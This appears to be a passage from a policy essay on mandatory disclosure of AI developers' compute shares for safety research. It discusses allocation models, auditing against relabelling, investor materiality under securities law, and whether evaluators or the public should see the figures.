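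A safety share alone also doesn't show which activity gave up the computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, new capabilities arrive on the same dates if the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, but later if it comes from capabilities research, which gives safety researchers more time but delays better products. Two developers could therefore both raise their safety shares from 4% to 10% with different effects on risk, and a reader would need the whole allocation to know which effect to expect.

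In Gan's baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. These numbers depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Like Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, Gan's model is more useful for showing what a budget figure leaves out than for choosing the right budget.

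The published share may also be inaccurate. Dean and Larsen think that a developer determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total computing power, the error would matter little for a capabilities share of 64% but could exceed a safety share of 4%. Their method is mainly meant to verify that developers are slowing capabilities research, and it is better suited to that than to measuring a small safety programme.

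### Steering as the purpose

The SEC said it did not want to influence how companies manage cyber risk, but many supporters of AI safety disclosure do want to influence developers. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices at one company attract staff and lead others to match them. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. A legislature can openly aim to influence developers, as long as it is willing to defend that aim.

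A rule requiring AI developers to publish the share of their resources spent on safety would be harder for the SEC to justify under Atkins's 2026 test against dictating corporate behaviour. Journalists would probably rank developers within hours of publication, and many supporters would favour the rule mainly because it would put pressure on developers to move up the ranking.

Relabelling is as much a risk here as with security budgets. Penhale could raise its reported share from 1% to 12% by counting 11 million chip-hours of ordinary research as safety work. To catch crude relabelling, Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects that the developer had counted as non-capabilities work, picked at random in proportion to their computing power. If Penhale had mislabelled 11 of its 12 million chip-hours, about 27 of the 30 descriptions would look wrong. If a developer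 had mislabelled only a tenth of the total, the chance that all 30 would be genuine is 0.9^30, or about 4%.

The check works only if the descriptions are honest and readers can recognise capabilities research. A developer could also move work to computers owned by another company, which Dean and Larsen identify as one of the most worrying loopholes. Even under a perfect audit, a developer could run large, simple safety experiments because they use many chip-hours, and neglect work that uses few, such as having experts read through a model's mistakes.

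### Whether investors need the figure

Tolland's security budget was too small to matter to its financial results, but an AI developer's safety spending might be large enough to affect its results. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so 1% of that total was nearly $100 million. Doubling or halving the share spent on safety could affect profits enough for investors to care, apart from its effect on risk.

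Anthropic's S-1 also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It would be odd to give shareholders this warning and then argue that no reasonable shareholder would care how much the company does to prevent such harm. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors could judge these better from a spending figure than from the filing's tone.

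Materiality is still an awkward basis for the rule. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, but a catastrophe could kill people who own no shares. A developer could reasonably conclude that a safety programme would benefit investors too little to justify its cost, even though the benefit to everyone else would easily justify it. Securities law would treat information about that programme as material only so far as it affected investors, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

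Anthropic is a partial exception because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted that purpose. The report would be a natural place to disclose the share of resources devoted to safety, but the law does not require it, and most other large developers have no such reporting duty.

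### Who should see the figures

The best argument for reporting figures confidentially is that an expert reader can see much more than a developer would ever publish. An evaluator could examine individual projects, ask why Penhale's head of safety never objects, and compare the answer with what junior researchers say. Amodei supports placing independent evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic plans to have them monitor measurements including its allocation of computing power. In Europe, the AI Office could play a similar role under Measure 8.2.

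METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred, but readers could not examine most of the evidence that mattered. They had to trust METR's judgement, and METR depended on Anthropic for access. A regulator with legal powers would be in a stronger position than a reviewer invited by the company, though it would need staff who could tell safety research from capabilities research.

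Dean and Larsen make the best case for publication. They propose that developers disclose their full allocation as often as every two weeks and have an outside auditor check it. Employees who knew a published figure was wrong could challenge it, and chief executives would have a strong reason to check their companies' records before signing. A published series would also settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's pledge, provided the company had defined the 20% at the start.

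They recommend starting with the frameworks that SB 53 requires before moving to financial filings, because false statements in financial filings carry greater liability. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every thirteen minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A materially false figure in a securities filing could lead to an SEC case and a claim by every shareholder who bought at an inflated price.

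The argument for requiring only process disclosure is mainly that no one knows much about what share of resources should go to safety. If regulators cannot say whether 6% is generous or negligent, publishing the share may give the public false confidence in whichever developer reports the largest one. A description of the process costs little, needs no agreed definition of safety and could be included starting with the next SB 53 framework. California and New York have both chosen this approach for governance. However, developers might write formulaic descriptions, as companies do under Item 106, and the clause's questions about objections and broken promises would only partly address this.

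A developer could combine these designs. Each quarter, it could publish the division of its computing power in five or six broad categories, using the same definition in every report, and show an evaluator the projects behind each category. It could add the staff count, which would help reveal a programme that uses many chips and few people. As with security budgets, consistency over time would matter more at first than consistency between companies.
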